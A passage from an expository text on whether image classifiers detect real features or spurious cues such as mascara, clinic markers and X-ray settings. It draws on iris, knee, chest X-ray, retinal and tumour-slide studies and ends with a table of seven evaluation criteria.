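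The researchers then checked the photographs for eye make-up. Just over 60 per cent of the women's images showed mascara or eyeliner, and none of the men's did. Mascara makes eyelashes thicker and darker. Lashes that the software fails to mask end up in what is supposed to be iris texture, while masking them makes the mask bigger, so that its size and shape become a clue to gender.

Several tests showed how little iris texture the predictions needed:

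- A simple threshold on average brightness separated men from women with make-up with better than 60 per cent accuracy. For men and women without make-up, it was no better than guessing.
- A network that received only the mask, with no iris texture, was about 60 per cent accurate.
- Accuracy hardly depended on the size of the image, even when the image was too small to contain much texture.

With person-disjoint splits, where nobody appears in both the training and test sets, the best method in the study reached 66 per cent, well below the 85 to 97 per cent in some earlier papers. The photographs still included make-up.

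Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018), in *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, followed up with 6,240 images of 2,005 people and 30 train-test splits, none of which had the same person in both sets. A fine-tuned network predicted gender with 80.8 per cent accuracy when given the whole eye region and 63.4 per cent when given only the unwrapped iris. When none of the women in the training set wore make-up, accuracy fell to 69.0 and 56.3 per cent. The test sets still included women with make-up, so the drop probably overstates how much the original networks relied on make-up.

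Their better test hid the parts of the rectangle that eyelids and lashes often cover. They calculated how often each position was clear across the whole collection, then applied the same mask to every image so that nothing about an individual could be inferred from the mask's shape. Accuracy was 64.2 per cent with nothing hidden, 56.8 per cent when they kept positions that were clear in at least 70 per cent of images, and 53.4 per cent when they kept only those that were almost always clear.

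Hiding more of an image could remove information whichever part is hidden, so the researchers compared two regions of equal area, one mostly clear and one where lids and lashes are common. The network did better on the region with lids and lashes. So most of the signal comes from around the iris, and the remaining few points above chance could come from real texture or leftover lashes.

Some later work disagrees. Tapia and Arellano (2019), in *Gender Classification from Iris Texture Images*, reported about 95 per cent accuracy for left eyes and 92 per cent for right eyes on the person-disjoint collection that the mascara study used. A standard texture filter reached only 62 to 67 per cent on the same images. The improvement came from training the filters on pictures of eyes and treating the edges of the rectangle differently. *A Study of Gender Classification Techniques Based on Iris Images*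 (2025), a survey, still treats the iris as promising for classifying gender.

A lucky choice of test set can't easily explain 95 per cent accuracy, because the test set had 300 people and the standard error is only about 1.3 percentage points. But Tapia and Arellano tried many combinations of filter size and number of filters and reported the best, which tends to inflate the result, and they didn't control for make-up. Their treatment of the edges also preserves the outline of the mask in the filtered image, and the mask alone predicts sex to some extent. None of these problems obviously accounts for a 30-point gain over the mascara study. Running their method on photographs without make-up, with one shared mask for everyone, would largely settle whether make-up or the mask explains the gain.

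### Beer and refried beans from knee X-rays

Mascara at least sits next to the iris. The clues in an X-ray can come from the building in which somebody took it.

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, traits that a knee shouldn't reveal. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the study used more than 25,000 X-rays, all from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

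These scores are modest, but the researchers ruled out "mere chance" as an explanation. They also rejected the idea that people's knees reveal whether they eat beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the institution that led the study, says the networks relied on variables such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site.

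An invented example shows how a clinic can predict a diet. Two clinics contribute equal numbers of X-rays. At the first, a share $p = 0.63$ of patients avoid beans, and at the second only $1 - p = 0.37$ do. A network that recognises the clinic and nothing else gives everyone at the first clinic the same high score and everyone at the second the same low one. A random bean avoider comes from the first clinic with probability $p$, and a random bean eater comes from the second with the same probability. Counting ties as half,

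$$\text{AUC} = p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p = 0.63$$

This network matches the real result without any information about knees. Within either clinic, its AUC is exactly 0.5 because everyone there has the same score, so calculating the AUC separately for each clinic would show that it only distinguishes the clinics.

Spurious correlations are harder to detect in real networks because a network can replace one clue with another. Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken, and that preventing it from learning one such element led it to learn another it had previously ignored. The team's attempts to remove these biases were only marginally successful. So a prediction that survives a control for the clinic may still depend on the machine or the date.

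The network may also have predicted beer drinking partly from differences in the patients' bodies. Beer drinking varies with sex and probably with weight, and both could affect how a knee looks. A network that used these differences would be responding to real anatomy, but not to beer drinking itself.

Heatmaps would have been little help here, because a map centred on the joint can't show whether the model used the shape of the bone or the way a particular machine rendered it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes the heatmaps that accompanied the bean predictions as spurious.

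### Race from chest X-rays

Race is a harder case, because the predictions are far more accurate and nobody has fully explained them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, define race as a social, political and legal construct, and used patients' self-reported race as ground truth. Race in this sense is not a part of the body, but it can have many correlates. Some are physical, such as average differences in bone density or rates of heart disease. Others are procedural, such as which hospital people go to, how ill they are when they arrive, and how staff position them for the X-ray.

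The researchers trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays and tested each network on all three. They also tried to predict race from patient records alone. Most of the figures below are for identifying Black patients.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same collection as in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
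| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

The networks also did well on X-rays with no diagnosed abnormality, and within each range of body-mass index. But the AUC was only 0.75 when the researchers gave the groups the same mix of diseases in the training data. Disease may therefore matter more than the diagnoses alone suggest, although equalising the groups may also have left far fewer images to train on.

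The study's most surprising results came from filtering the images. A *low-pass filter* keeps broad variations in brightness and removes fine detail, while a *high-pass filter* does the opposite. Networks trained on high-pass images still predicted race well after filtering had removed every recognisable structure and the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the pictures were X-rays. Low-pass filtering significantly reduced performance only once it had visibly degraded the images. At a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance.

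The information was also spread across the image. Removing any one of nine squares made little difference, and in most cases the networks predicted almost as well from a single square as from the whole image. If they had relied on one anatomical sign, such as the shape of a rib, most of the squares should have been useless. The result fits something that affects the whole image, such as exposure, image processing or the general build of the body.

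To compare networks with people, Gichoya and colleagues relied mainly on a widespread belief among radiologists that identifying race from X-rays is almost impossible. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) measured radiologists' performance and found that a large medical image-and-text model encoded significantly more information about race than they could extract. So networks probably predict self-reported race from X-rays better than people do.

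Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks don't depend on local differences in how hospitals image different patients, because the networks worked across hospitals and also when all the images came from one site or one type of machine. Differences between machines or sites are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But staff can use the same machine differently for different patients, and hospitals may share those habits, so a network that learned them in one hospital could also do well in another.

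### How much the X-ray settings explain

Lotter (2024, *Nature Communications*) studied how acquisition settings, the choices staff make when they take an X-ray, affect these predictions. According to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), the study showed that technical parameters such as view position contribute heavily to the recognition of race. In the usual view, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. When a patient can't stand, staff often take the X-ray from front to back, which changes how the chest looks. If one racial group gets this view more often than another, the view is a clue to race. Lotter also found that reducing the influence of such settings reduced underdiagnosis bias, a tendency to miss disease more often in some groups.

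Other studies also suggest that anatomy isn't the whole explanation. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether race can be predicted from the number of pixels of each shade of grey. Sutariya and Petersen report that it can, even though these counts contain no shapes. Exposure and processing affect the counts, but so do bone and fat, so the result doesn't show whether the clues come from the imaging procedure or the patient's body. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) found that artificially varying the training images made race harder to detect, which suggests that some of the clues are superficial.

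Sutariya and Petersen studied networks trained to diagnose disease. They used only frontal views and one X-ray per patient, froze each trained network, and added a new final layer trained to predict race from its activations. The AUC was 0.639 on X-rays from the same collection and 0.623 on 51,627 X-rays from another. Because the frozen networks had never been trained to predict race, the fall from 0.97 can't be attributed to the use of frontal views.

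Cropping the images to a box around the lungs didn't change the AUC for race within the original collection (0.641), but lowered it to 0.593 on the other collection. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered it further there, to 0.566, and also reduced the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. So some of the information about race that carried over to another hospital probably came from outside the lungs. The diagnoses may not have depended on that information, since Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks contained about as much information about race as a network trained only on ImageNet.

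In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and say that models tell racial groups apart by differences in how the images were acquired, not by anatomy. Their system writes captions for small samples of X-rays, asks a language model to suggest differences between two groups, and ranks each suggestion by how much better it fits one group than the other on average. This is a good way to find possible explanations, but it doesn't show that a classifier uses any of them, because two groups of images can differ in ways that don't affect the classifier's score. On the system's own benchmark, its top suggestion was right 47 per cent of the time.

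None of these studies measures how much of the networks' performance the known causes explain. The patient characteristics that Gichoya and colleagues combined reach an AUC of 0.65, and acquisition settings clearly add to that. But nobody has shown that the known causes together reach 0.97, so a substantial part of the performance is still unexplained.

### Testing for rival causes

The mascara study began with a list of rival causes. A general version would include anything that differs between the groups and can affect the image. For X-rays, that means the patient's body and illnesses, the machine, its settings, the site, the date and the software that saved the file. Researchers need to record these when they collect the images. Kuehlkamp and colleagues could add notes about mascara years later because it was visible, but nobody can reliably tell from an X-ray which version of the software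 processed it.

Once a cause is on the list, researchers can match the groups on it or remove it. The best way to match is to compare each person with themselves. The 2018 iris collection includes 143 women photographed both with and without make-up, so researchers could compare a classifier's scores for each woman's two conditions. Her iris texture is essentially the same in both, so a consistent change in the score would point to the make-up. However, matching usually leaves less data, and it can only balance causes that somebody has recorded.

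Another test is whether the same score predicts the rival cause. For the iris, this would mean measuring how well the sex score separates women with make-up from women without it. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that make-up has little influence, while a high AUC would make it a plausible explanation. The test should use the original score, because training a new final layer, as Sutariya and Petersen did for race, shows what information the network contains, which may include information that doesn't affect the original score.

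Splitting the data by person stops a network from passing the test by recognising individuals. Splitting by site stops it from passing by recognising the hospital, which is especially important when one hospital has more patients with the disease. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes pneumonia and COVID-19 models that had learned which institution an X-ray came from. Such a model can score well on new patients from the same institutions but fail elsewhere.

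Passing a test at another site is weaker evidence than failing one. Women wear mascara in many countries, so a network that relied on it could easily pass at another university. High test accuracy on CIFAR-10 left a similar doubt, because the training and test images came from one source and could share the same patterns. Testing at a different site helps only if the rival cause is absent there, as in a collection where nobody wears make-up, or is related to the label differently.

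When all the known causes have failed to explain a prediction, it's tempting to conclude that the network has found something new in the body. But many weak clues can add up to a strong prediction, as in the example of 1,000 pixels that were each slightly brighter in pictures of cats. If the clues are independent and each follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

$$z(\text{AUC}_{\text{all}})^2 = \sum_i z(\text{AUC}_i)^2$$

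where $z$ is the same function as in the formula for $d'$. For an AUC of 0.65, $z^2$ is about 0.15, and for 0.97 it is about 3.5. So 24 clues as weak as all of the patient characteristics combined would be enough to reach 0.97. Real clues overlap, so it would take more of them, but an X-ray has many thousands of pixels in which to find them.

A network that worked this way could predict race far better than a radiologist without detecting any single feature that the radiologist had missed. Some of its clues might be real physical differences that people overlook, and others might reflect the X-ray department's practices. We can't infer the mix from the size of the unexplained part, because that size depends on which causes researchers recorded as well as on what the network found. If hospitals hadn't recorded view position, more of the prediction would be unexplained, even though the networks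 would be the same.

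## Retinal photographs and tumour slides: features described only after a network used them

Researchers who work on retinal photographs have tried not only to rule out rival causes but also to find out what a network uses, describe it, and check whether people can then see it too.

A *fundus photograph* shows the back of the eye through the pupil. The optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, appears as a bright patch. Arteries and veins spread out from the disc and arch around the macula, whose centre, the fovea, gives the sharpest vision. Ophthalmologists have examined the back of the eye since the mid-1800s without finding a way to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

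In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on about 1.78 million retinal photographs, mainly to predict risk factors for heart disease. The network also predicted sex, with an AUC of 0.97.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, got a similar result with a Google tool that lets clinicians train a network without writing code. They used 173,819 photographs of 84,743 people from UK Biobank, a large health study. (Their abstract gives 84,743 as the number of photographs.) The AUC was 0.93 and the accuracy 86.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

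Almost all of that fall came from diseased eyes. The network correctly classified 69.4 per cent of the 108 eyes with disease at the fovea, and 85.4 per cent of the other 144. Korot and colleagues took this as a sign that the fovea matters for the prediction.

The contrast shows that the network is less reliable on eyes with disease at the fovea, but it's weak evidence about which part of the retina the network uses. The researchers compared two groups of patients instead of altering only the fovea, and the diseased eyes may well have damage elsewhere too. The abstract calls the 144 eyes healthy, but the researchers had checked them only for disease near the fovea. Age, at least, made no difference to the network's accuracy. The network was also trained mostly on healthy volunteers, so an unfamiliar lesion could disturb the score wherever the evidence for sex lies.

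Another result from Korot and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a small clue at the fovea. They had set aside 714 UK Biobank photographs that failed a quality check requiring a good view of the disc, the macula and the main vessels, and the network still classified 77.0 per cent of them correctly. Some of these photographs may show one region well and another badly, but the result suggests that the network doesn't need fine detail in any one place.

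### Where the clues are

Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps, which highlighted the optic disc in 78 per cent of a sample and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. The ophthalmologists who reviewed them also often mentioned the macula. These are the main structures in a fundus photograph, so the maps did little to narrow down which features the network used, even setting aside general doubts about heatmaps.

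In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared photographs aimed at different parts of the retina, using 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore. The AUC for predicting gender was 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 when they made one prediction per person.

| Photograph centred on | AUC, younger group (40 to 65) | AUC, older group (over 65) |
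|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Macula | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Periphery | 0.85 | 0.76 |

On 649 peripheral photographs that did not include the disc, the AUC was 0.69. Betzler and colleagues concluded that the disc is the main structure the network uses. That's plausible, but photographs without a disc also differ from the others in other ways, and an AUC of 0.69 means there is still a fair amount of information outside the disc. Betzler and colleagues also describe a study in which Kim and colleagues erased either the fovea or the vessels and painted over the gap, and the AUC fell. This is closer to a proper test because the rest of each photograph stayed the same, although the painted patch was unlike anything in the network's training data.

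Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) restricted the network instead of the photograph. Their BagNet scores small patches one at a time and averages the results, so it can't measure the distance between the disc and the fovea or compare vessels on opposite sides of the image. It predicted sex as well as an ordinary Inception network. The large-scale geometry of the retina therefore isn't necessary for the prediction, although an ordinary network might still use it. The disc gave most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female", but the study did not identify which features of either region provided that evidence.

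The clue could also have come from outside the retina. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) list the guesses that ophthalmologists offered them, including a "whimsical" one that the network was picking up mascara or eyelashes. This guess seems more plausible after the iris studies, but they report no test of it.

Some evidence for a real difference between male and female retinas comes from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to record the layers of the retina in depth. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images from a mixed group of eye patients and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from fundus photographs and 0.90 from full OCT volumes. A peculiarity of fundus cameras can't explain the OCT result, but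 the two networks may not have used the same difference between the sexes.

### Measuring what people can name

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in color fundus photographs that can be used by humans*, measured features that ophthalmologists already had names for, rather than examining the network. In photographs of about 110 young adults, they recorded colours around the disc, the shape of the disc, and the angles and paths of the vessels. Women's retinas were greener and bluer around the disc, the disc was more oval, and the artery above the macula ran closer to the fovea. A regression that combined the measurements to predict sex scored 77.9 per cent. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Sex determination using color fundus parameters in older adults*, repeated the study with 42 measurements on people over 40 from the Japanese island of Kumejima, and the score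 was 80.4 per cent.

In a later study, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, set the 80.4 per cent against 97 per cent for the network. The comparison is unfair to the measurements, because the 97 is an AUC and not an accuracy. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal spread, and there are as many men as women, the best possible accuracy satisfies

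$$z(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{z(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Korot and colleagues' AUC of 0.93 should give an accuracy of 85 per cent, and the actual accuracy was 86.5 per cent. Poplin and colleagues' AUC of 0.97 would give about 91 per cent, so the gap is more like 80 per cent against 91.

The 80.4 per cent figure may not be an accuracy either. The Kumejima papers call it one, but their methods sections describe measuring accuracy by AUC, and *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* gives the earlier 77.9 per cent as an AUC. The distinction affects the estimate of how much of the network's performance the named features recover. Measured by $z(\text{AUC})^2$, which adds up across independent clues, they recover about 41 per cent if 80.4 is an accuracy and 21 per cent if it is an AUC. Both estimates are rough because the networks and the regression were tested on different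 populations.

Yamashita and colleagues chose their measurements from clinical knowledge. Even a perfect match in accuracy would not show that a network uses these features, because two methods can reach the same accuracy with different clues. To find out, one would have to change the colour or the vessel angles in a photograph and see whether the network's score changes.

The Kumejima work is more useful as a lesson in rival causes. Its regression gives each eye a number from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), called the *fundus sex index*. In the 2026 study, smokers averaged 0.39 and non-smokers 0.57. Sex can explain this gap without any effect of smoking on the retina, because 69.5 per cent of the men smoked, compared with 15.1 per cent of the women. The index did not differ between smokers and non-smokers of the same sex.

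A network could also predict smoking by inferring sex from the photograph. On Kumejima, sex alone predicted smoking with an AUC of 0.78, while Poplin and colleagues' network achieved 0.71. Smoking rates probably differ less between men and women in the populations used for that network, so sex is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it would be worth calculating the AUC separately for men and women.

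Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, applied the same check to body size. Height had a correlation of −0.40 with the index in the whole group but almost none within either sex, so the index isn't just a measure of height. Eyeball length still correlated weakly with the index within each sex, at −0.12 for men and −0.13 for women, so longer eyes may explain a small part of what makes a retina look masculine.

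### Following the network to a feature

Dieck and colleagues started with their own network, which was 82.9 per cent accurate on UK Biobank photographs. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80 per cent of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula had a strong effect in about half.

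They then tried to explain these regions. They drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the boxes' sizes and positions were little help in telling men from women. Another idea was that the network detected a patchy pattern in the retina, which might arise because women usually have two X chromosomes in each cell and switch one off at random. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the pattern. Like the picture of the bird without the branch, their photographs test the network with the suspected feature missing, but here it is missing naturally. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it can't have depended much on such a pattern.

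Finally, the researchers looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and noticed that the vessels left the disc at different angles in men and women. Measurements confirmed that the angle correlated with sex. But the researchers had noticed it in extreme examples, and the experiments with strongly activating photographs showed that such examples can be a poor guide to the rest.

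Dieck and colleagues used an online quiz to test whether people could use the angle. A tutorial explained what to look for, followed by 50 practice photographs with answers and 50 test photographs. About 210 people finished the quiz, including 30 ophthalmologists, who did no better than the others. The average score was 54 per cent, slightly better than guessing.

The best participants scored around 70 per cent, but luck could produce scores that high on a test of only 50 photographs. If everyone's true ability were 54 per cent, about three or four people in 210 would still score 70 per cent or higher. However, Dieck and colleagues found that people who took the test several times tended to improve.

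Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues were more systematic in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They used heatmaps and synthesised images only to generate ideas, and tested those ideas on separate photographs.

1. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.
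2. They used the network to alter fundus photographs so that they looked more male or more female to it. The male versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc. From these pictures and the heatmaps, the team wrote down 14 specific differences to look for.
3. They measured all 14 on 100 new photographs and took nine forward.
4. They measured the nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for testing several things at once. Five held up.

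The effect sizes below are differences between the male and female averages, in standard deviations.

| Measurement | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching points in the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Brightness around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area covered by vessels, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
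| Area of the disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, whole picture | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect shrank in the second sample, most of them drastically. This is normal when researchers pick the largest differences from a small sample, and it's why they check them in a second one. Without that check, the paper would have reported, on seemingly strong evidence, that men have larger optic discs and smaller vessel-free zones.

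The evidence for the five features that passed is weaker than the table suggests. Two of them only just passed, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The 500 photographs in the last two steps appear to come from only 367 patients, but the tests treated every photograph as independent. All 500 photographs came from the Vancouver hospital that supplied part of the training set, so photographs from another hospital would be a better check.

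The differences are also small. A difference of 0.30 standard deviations gives an AUC of only 0.58. All five features together would reach about 0.65 if they were independent, which they can't be, because a retina with more branches also has more branching points and a greater total length of vessel. The features may account for much of what this modest network did, but their combined AUC would be far below 0.97.

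### Teaching the difference to people

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs. Each trial showed a man's retina beside a woman's, and the participant had to pick the man's. Participants completed 100 trials, trained for about 15 minutes with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with answers, and then completed another 100 trials.

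| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

The first column shows the human baseline, which is no better than guessing. Years of examining retinas had not taught the ophthalmologists to recognise a patient's sex from them, and they did not learn to do so faster than the novices.

These percentages can be compared directly with a network's AUC, which is also a rate of correct choices between pairs. The trained participants' score was equivalent to an AUC of 0.66, level with the researchers' own network on one test set and somewhat below it on the other. Poplin and colleagues' network would choose correctly in about 97 of 100 pairs.

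It's less certain that the named features caused the improvement. Participants got both a lesson and the answers to 50 practice pairs, and no group got the answers without the lesson. Since the five features combined would probably give less than 0.65, participants may have learned something from the pairs that they hadn't been taught. A third group, taught a set of invented differences, would help settle this.

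The same team later studied eyes damaged by diabetes in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). They matched 2,967 photographs of men's and women's eyes for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, and their two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heatmaps highlighted the macula in women's eyes and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's. The researchers suggest that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but acknowledge that the heatmaps don't identify the feature or lesion behind the prediction.

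A simpler explanation is that the network may draw its evidence for "female" from the macula in everyone. Each map showed the evidence for the network's answer, and the team looked at correctly classified photographs, so every woman's map showed evidence for "female" and every man's showed evidence for "male". Ilanchezian's network had the same division between macula and disc, in a study that wasn't about diabetes. Making the "female" map for men's eyes, and the "male" map for women's, would show whether the difference lies in the patients or in the two output scores.

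### Tumour cells beside fat

Finding a hidden feature in a tumour has practical importance beyond showing that a network can do it. Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of a tumour under the microscope, partly to judge how dangerous it is.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 3,652 cases to predict from tumour slides whether patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer would die of the disease. It predicted five-year survival moderately well, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 on two further sets of patients.

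The researchers then asked why the network's risk score differed between patients. Facts doctors already record, such as how deep the tumour had grown, whether it had reached the lymph nodes and how abnormal its cells looked, explained only 18 per cent of the variance.

To find the rest, the researchers cut the slides into small patches and ran these through a second network, which had been trained to judge how alike two images are. They grouped patches with similar activations into clusters, measured how much of each cluster a patient's slides contained, and checked which clusters went with a high risk score. The clusters together explained 73 to 80 per cent of the variance in the risk score. Because the second network had not been trained on survival, the clusters reflect appearance, and the researchers had to find their link with the risk score.

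Wulczyn and colleagues measured how well their features predict the network's score, a question the retinal studies mostly leave open. Yamashita and colleagues, for example, measured how well their features predict sex, which reveals little about the network. A cluster in Wulczyn's study can still correlate with a high score without causing it, and not every cluster has an obvious name.

The cluster most strongly associated with high risk looked distinct, with small clumps of poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that no longer resemble the tissue they came from) right next to fat. The researchers called it the *tumour-adipose feature*. The amount of it predicted survival on its own, and people asked to identify patches of it were right 87.0 to 95.5 per cent of the time. Those percentages count an answer as right when it matches the clustering, so they measure whether people can learn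 the category and cannot show a person doing better than the network.

Survival provides an independent check. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), two pathologists scored the feature by eye in 258 consecutive cases from the University of Milano-Bicocca. They recorded whether it was absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. They found it in 120 cases, and it was widespread in 63 of them.

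On whether the feature was widespread, the two agreed in 90 per cent of cases. Since it usually wasn't, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 68 per cent. So they achieved roughly two thirds of the agreement that was available beyond chance. That's decent for a judgement made down a microscope, though two pathologists are too few to show how others would do.

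After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of those without it (a hazard ratio of 1.55, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.25). For widespread cases the hazard ratio was 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85). Both intervals are wide, and the lower end of the first is close to 1, which would mean no effect.

Tumour depth may partly explain why the feature is linked to worse outcomes, since a tumour has to grow through the bowel wall to reach the fat around it, and deeper tumours are more dangerous. But reaching fat can't be the whole explanation, because every stage II colon cancer has already grown that far. Adjusting for stage is still a fairly coarse control, and the feature may occur alongside other warning signs. Pathologists already regarded small clumps of poorly differentiated cells as a bad sign in bowel cancer, so the new finding may mainly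 be their position beside fat.

### When people have learned the feature

How a network compares with people depends on what those people have been told. Delavari and colleagues' small network was clearly superhuman at telling men's retinas from women's when compared with untrained ophthalmologists. Fifteen minutes later, after the ophthalmologists had been given a hint about where to look, most of that advantage had gone, though the network was the same and their eyesight presumably was too.

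Delavari and colleagues compare this with sorting day-old chicks by sex, which takes professionals years to master. When Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to beginners, the beginners quickly did about as well as the professionals. It would be odd to say that the professionals had superhuman vision before the feature was explained.

Outperforming untrained people supports only the claim that a unit uses something they don't know to look for. To show that it can detect something they can't, researchers need to compare it with people who have had the feature explained and have practised with feedback. Poplin and colleagues' network might well meet that standard for predicting sex overall, since no group of trained people has come close to its 97 correct pairs in 100. But those people had learned only a few weak clues in a quarter of an hour, and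 nobody has shown which features account for the difference.

Pathologists could always have seen tumour cells next to fat, but the network's use of the tumour-adipose feature suggested that this arrangement was worth recording. No one has shown that a network finds the feature more reliably than a pathologist who knows about it, so this should not be called superhuman detection. It may be more useful than superhuman detection, though, because a pathologist can now score the feature without the network.

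Teaching people to recognise a feature also rules out some spurious explanations. Two pathologists who score slides by eye can't use faint traces of a scanner or a compression program, so such traces can't explain the hazard ratios from Milan. But teaching doesn't rule out spurious clues that people can see. Anyone who learned to look for mascara would get better at picking out the women in a set of iris photographs without learning anything about irises.

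A failed lesson is harder to interpret. The 54 per cent average in Dieck and colleagues' quiz could mean that vessel angles are a weak clue, that the tutorial explained them badly, or that the network relies mostly on something else. The network could also be adding up many weak clues, as the X-ray networks may do, in which case there may be no single feature for a teacher to point to, even if every clue is real.

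## The criteria compared across the cases

Each experiment on these units excludes one way of being wrong, so a claim of superhuman detection needs several of them. Seven criteria cover the failures that have come up:

1. *Whole range*: the unit follows the feature from its weakest responses to its strongest. This excludes units like AlexNet's monarch neuron, whose top images were a poor guide to the rest.
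2. *Feature alone*: adding or removing the feature changes the activation while known correlates stay the same. This excludes a unit that responds to the branch and not the bird.
3. *Irrelevant changes*: the response survives changes that leave the feature in place. This excludes a unit that works only for lines of one thickness.
4. *Mechanism*: the weights show how the network computes the response. This makes it less likely that the unit has a second cause of firing that nobody thought to test.
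5. *Ground truth*: something other than the unit and the labellers settles whether the feature is present. This excludes marking either side by its own answers.
6. *Fair baseline*: people answer the same question about the same images, with equal viewing conditions, time and training. This excludes a lead that comes from a tired labeller, or from practice that only the network had.
7. *Other sources*: the result holds on data that somebody else collected. This excludes many features that predict the label only through an accident of one collection.

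Criteria 1 to 4 establish that a unit detects a feature, and criteria 5 and 6 establish that it does so better than people. Criterion 7 mainly concerns whether the feature is a proper basis for the label.

In the table, "failed" means a test went against the claim. For criteria 5 and 6, it means somebody compared the unit with a person but the criterion was not met. "Untested" means the studies behind the case reported no test of that criterion. Several "partly met" entries are judgement calls.

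| Unit, and the feature proposed for it | 1. Whole range | 2. Feature alone | 3. Irrelevant changes | 4. Mechanism | 5. Ground truth | 6. Fair baseline | 7. Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3b:379: curves near one orientation | partly met | partly met | partly met | met | failed | failed | partly met |
| High-low frequency detectors: fine texture beside coarse | untested | met | partly met | met | untested | untested | partly met |
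| Closed-outline network: closure | untested | partly met | failed | untested | met | partly met | untested |
| AlexNet trained on contour paths: aligned elements | partly met | met | untested | untested | met | partly met | untested |
| "Hummingbird" direction: bird feeders | untested | partly met | partly met | untested | untested | untested | failed |
| Networks using invisible CIFAR-10 patterns: no feature stated | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | partly met |
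| Sex score from the iris: iris texture | untested | failed | failed | untested | partly met | untested | untested |
| Race score from chest X-rays: no feature stated | untested | untested | partly met | untested | partly met | partly met | met |
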